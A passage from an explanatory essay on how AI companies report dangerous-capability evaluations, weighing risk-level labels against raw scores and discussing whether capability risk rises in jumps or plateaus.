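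**A level is easier to understand than a set of numbers.** Readers can tell what the company must do from a label such as "High" or "critical level not reached", but not from a percentage. However, the label hides any movement within the level. The two invented models, which solved 12 and 28 of the tasks, would both be "below the capability threshold", although the newer one's odds of success are almost three times as high. Alert thresholds and Google's tracked levels help by adding steps, but each step still hides the movement within it. A company can also redefine a level, as Anthropic did in August with its threshold for novel weapons. If a company published the level with the score on an unchanged test, readers could see what the company must do and how fast the model is approaching the next level.

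**Stressing that risk is nonlinear can lead readers to overestimate it.** Someone who has learned that risk can jump may treat every low score as a sign that catastrophe is near. That would be as mistaken as assuming that risk rises in proportion to scores, because risk can also plateau while scores rise.

A company should therefore say which pattern it expects and why. If three models in a row had failed at the same stage of the simulated attack while their scores on separate tasks doubled, the company would have reason to expect the plateau to last a while longer. A warning about a sudden jump also needs evidence, such as a named skill that the model lacks and some sign that newer models are acquiring it.
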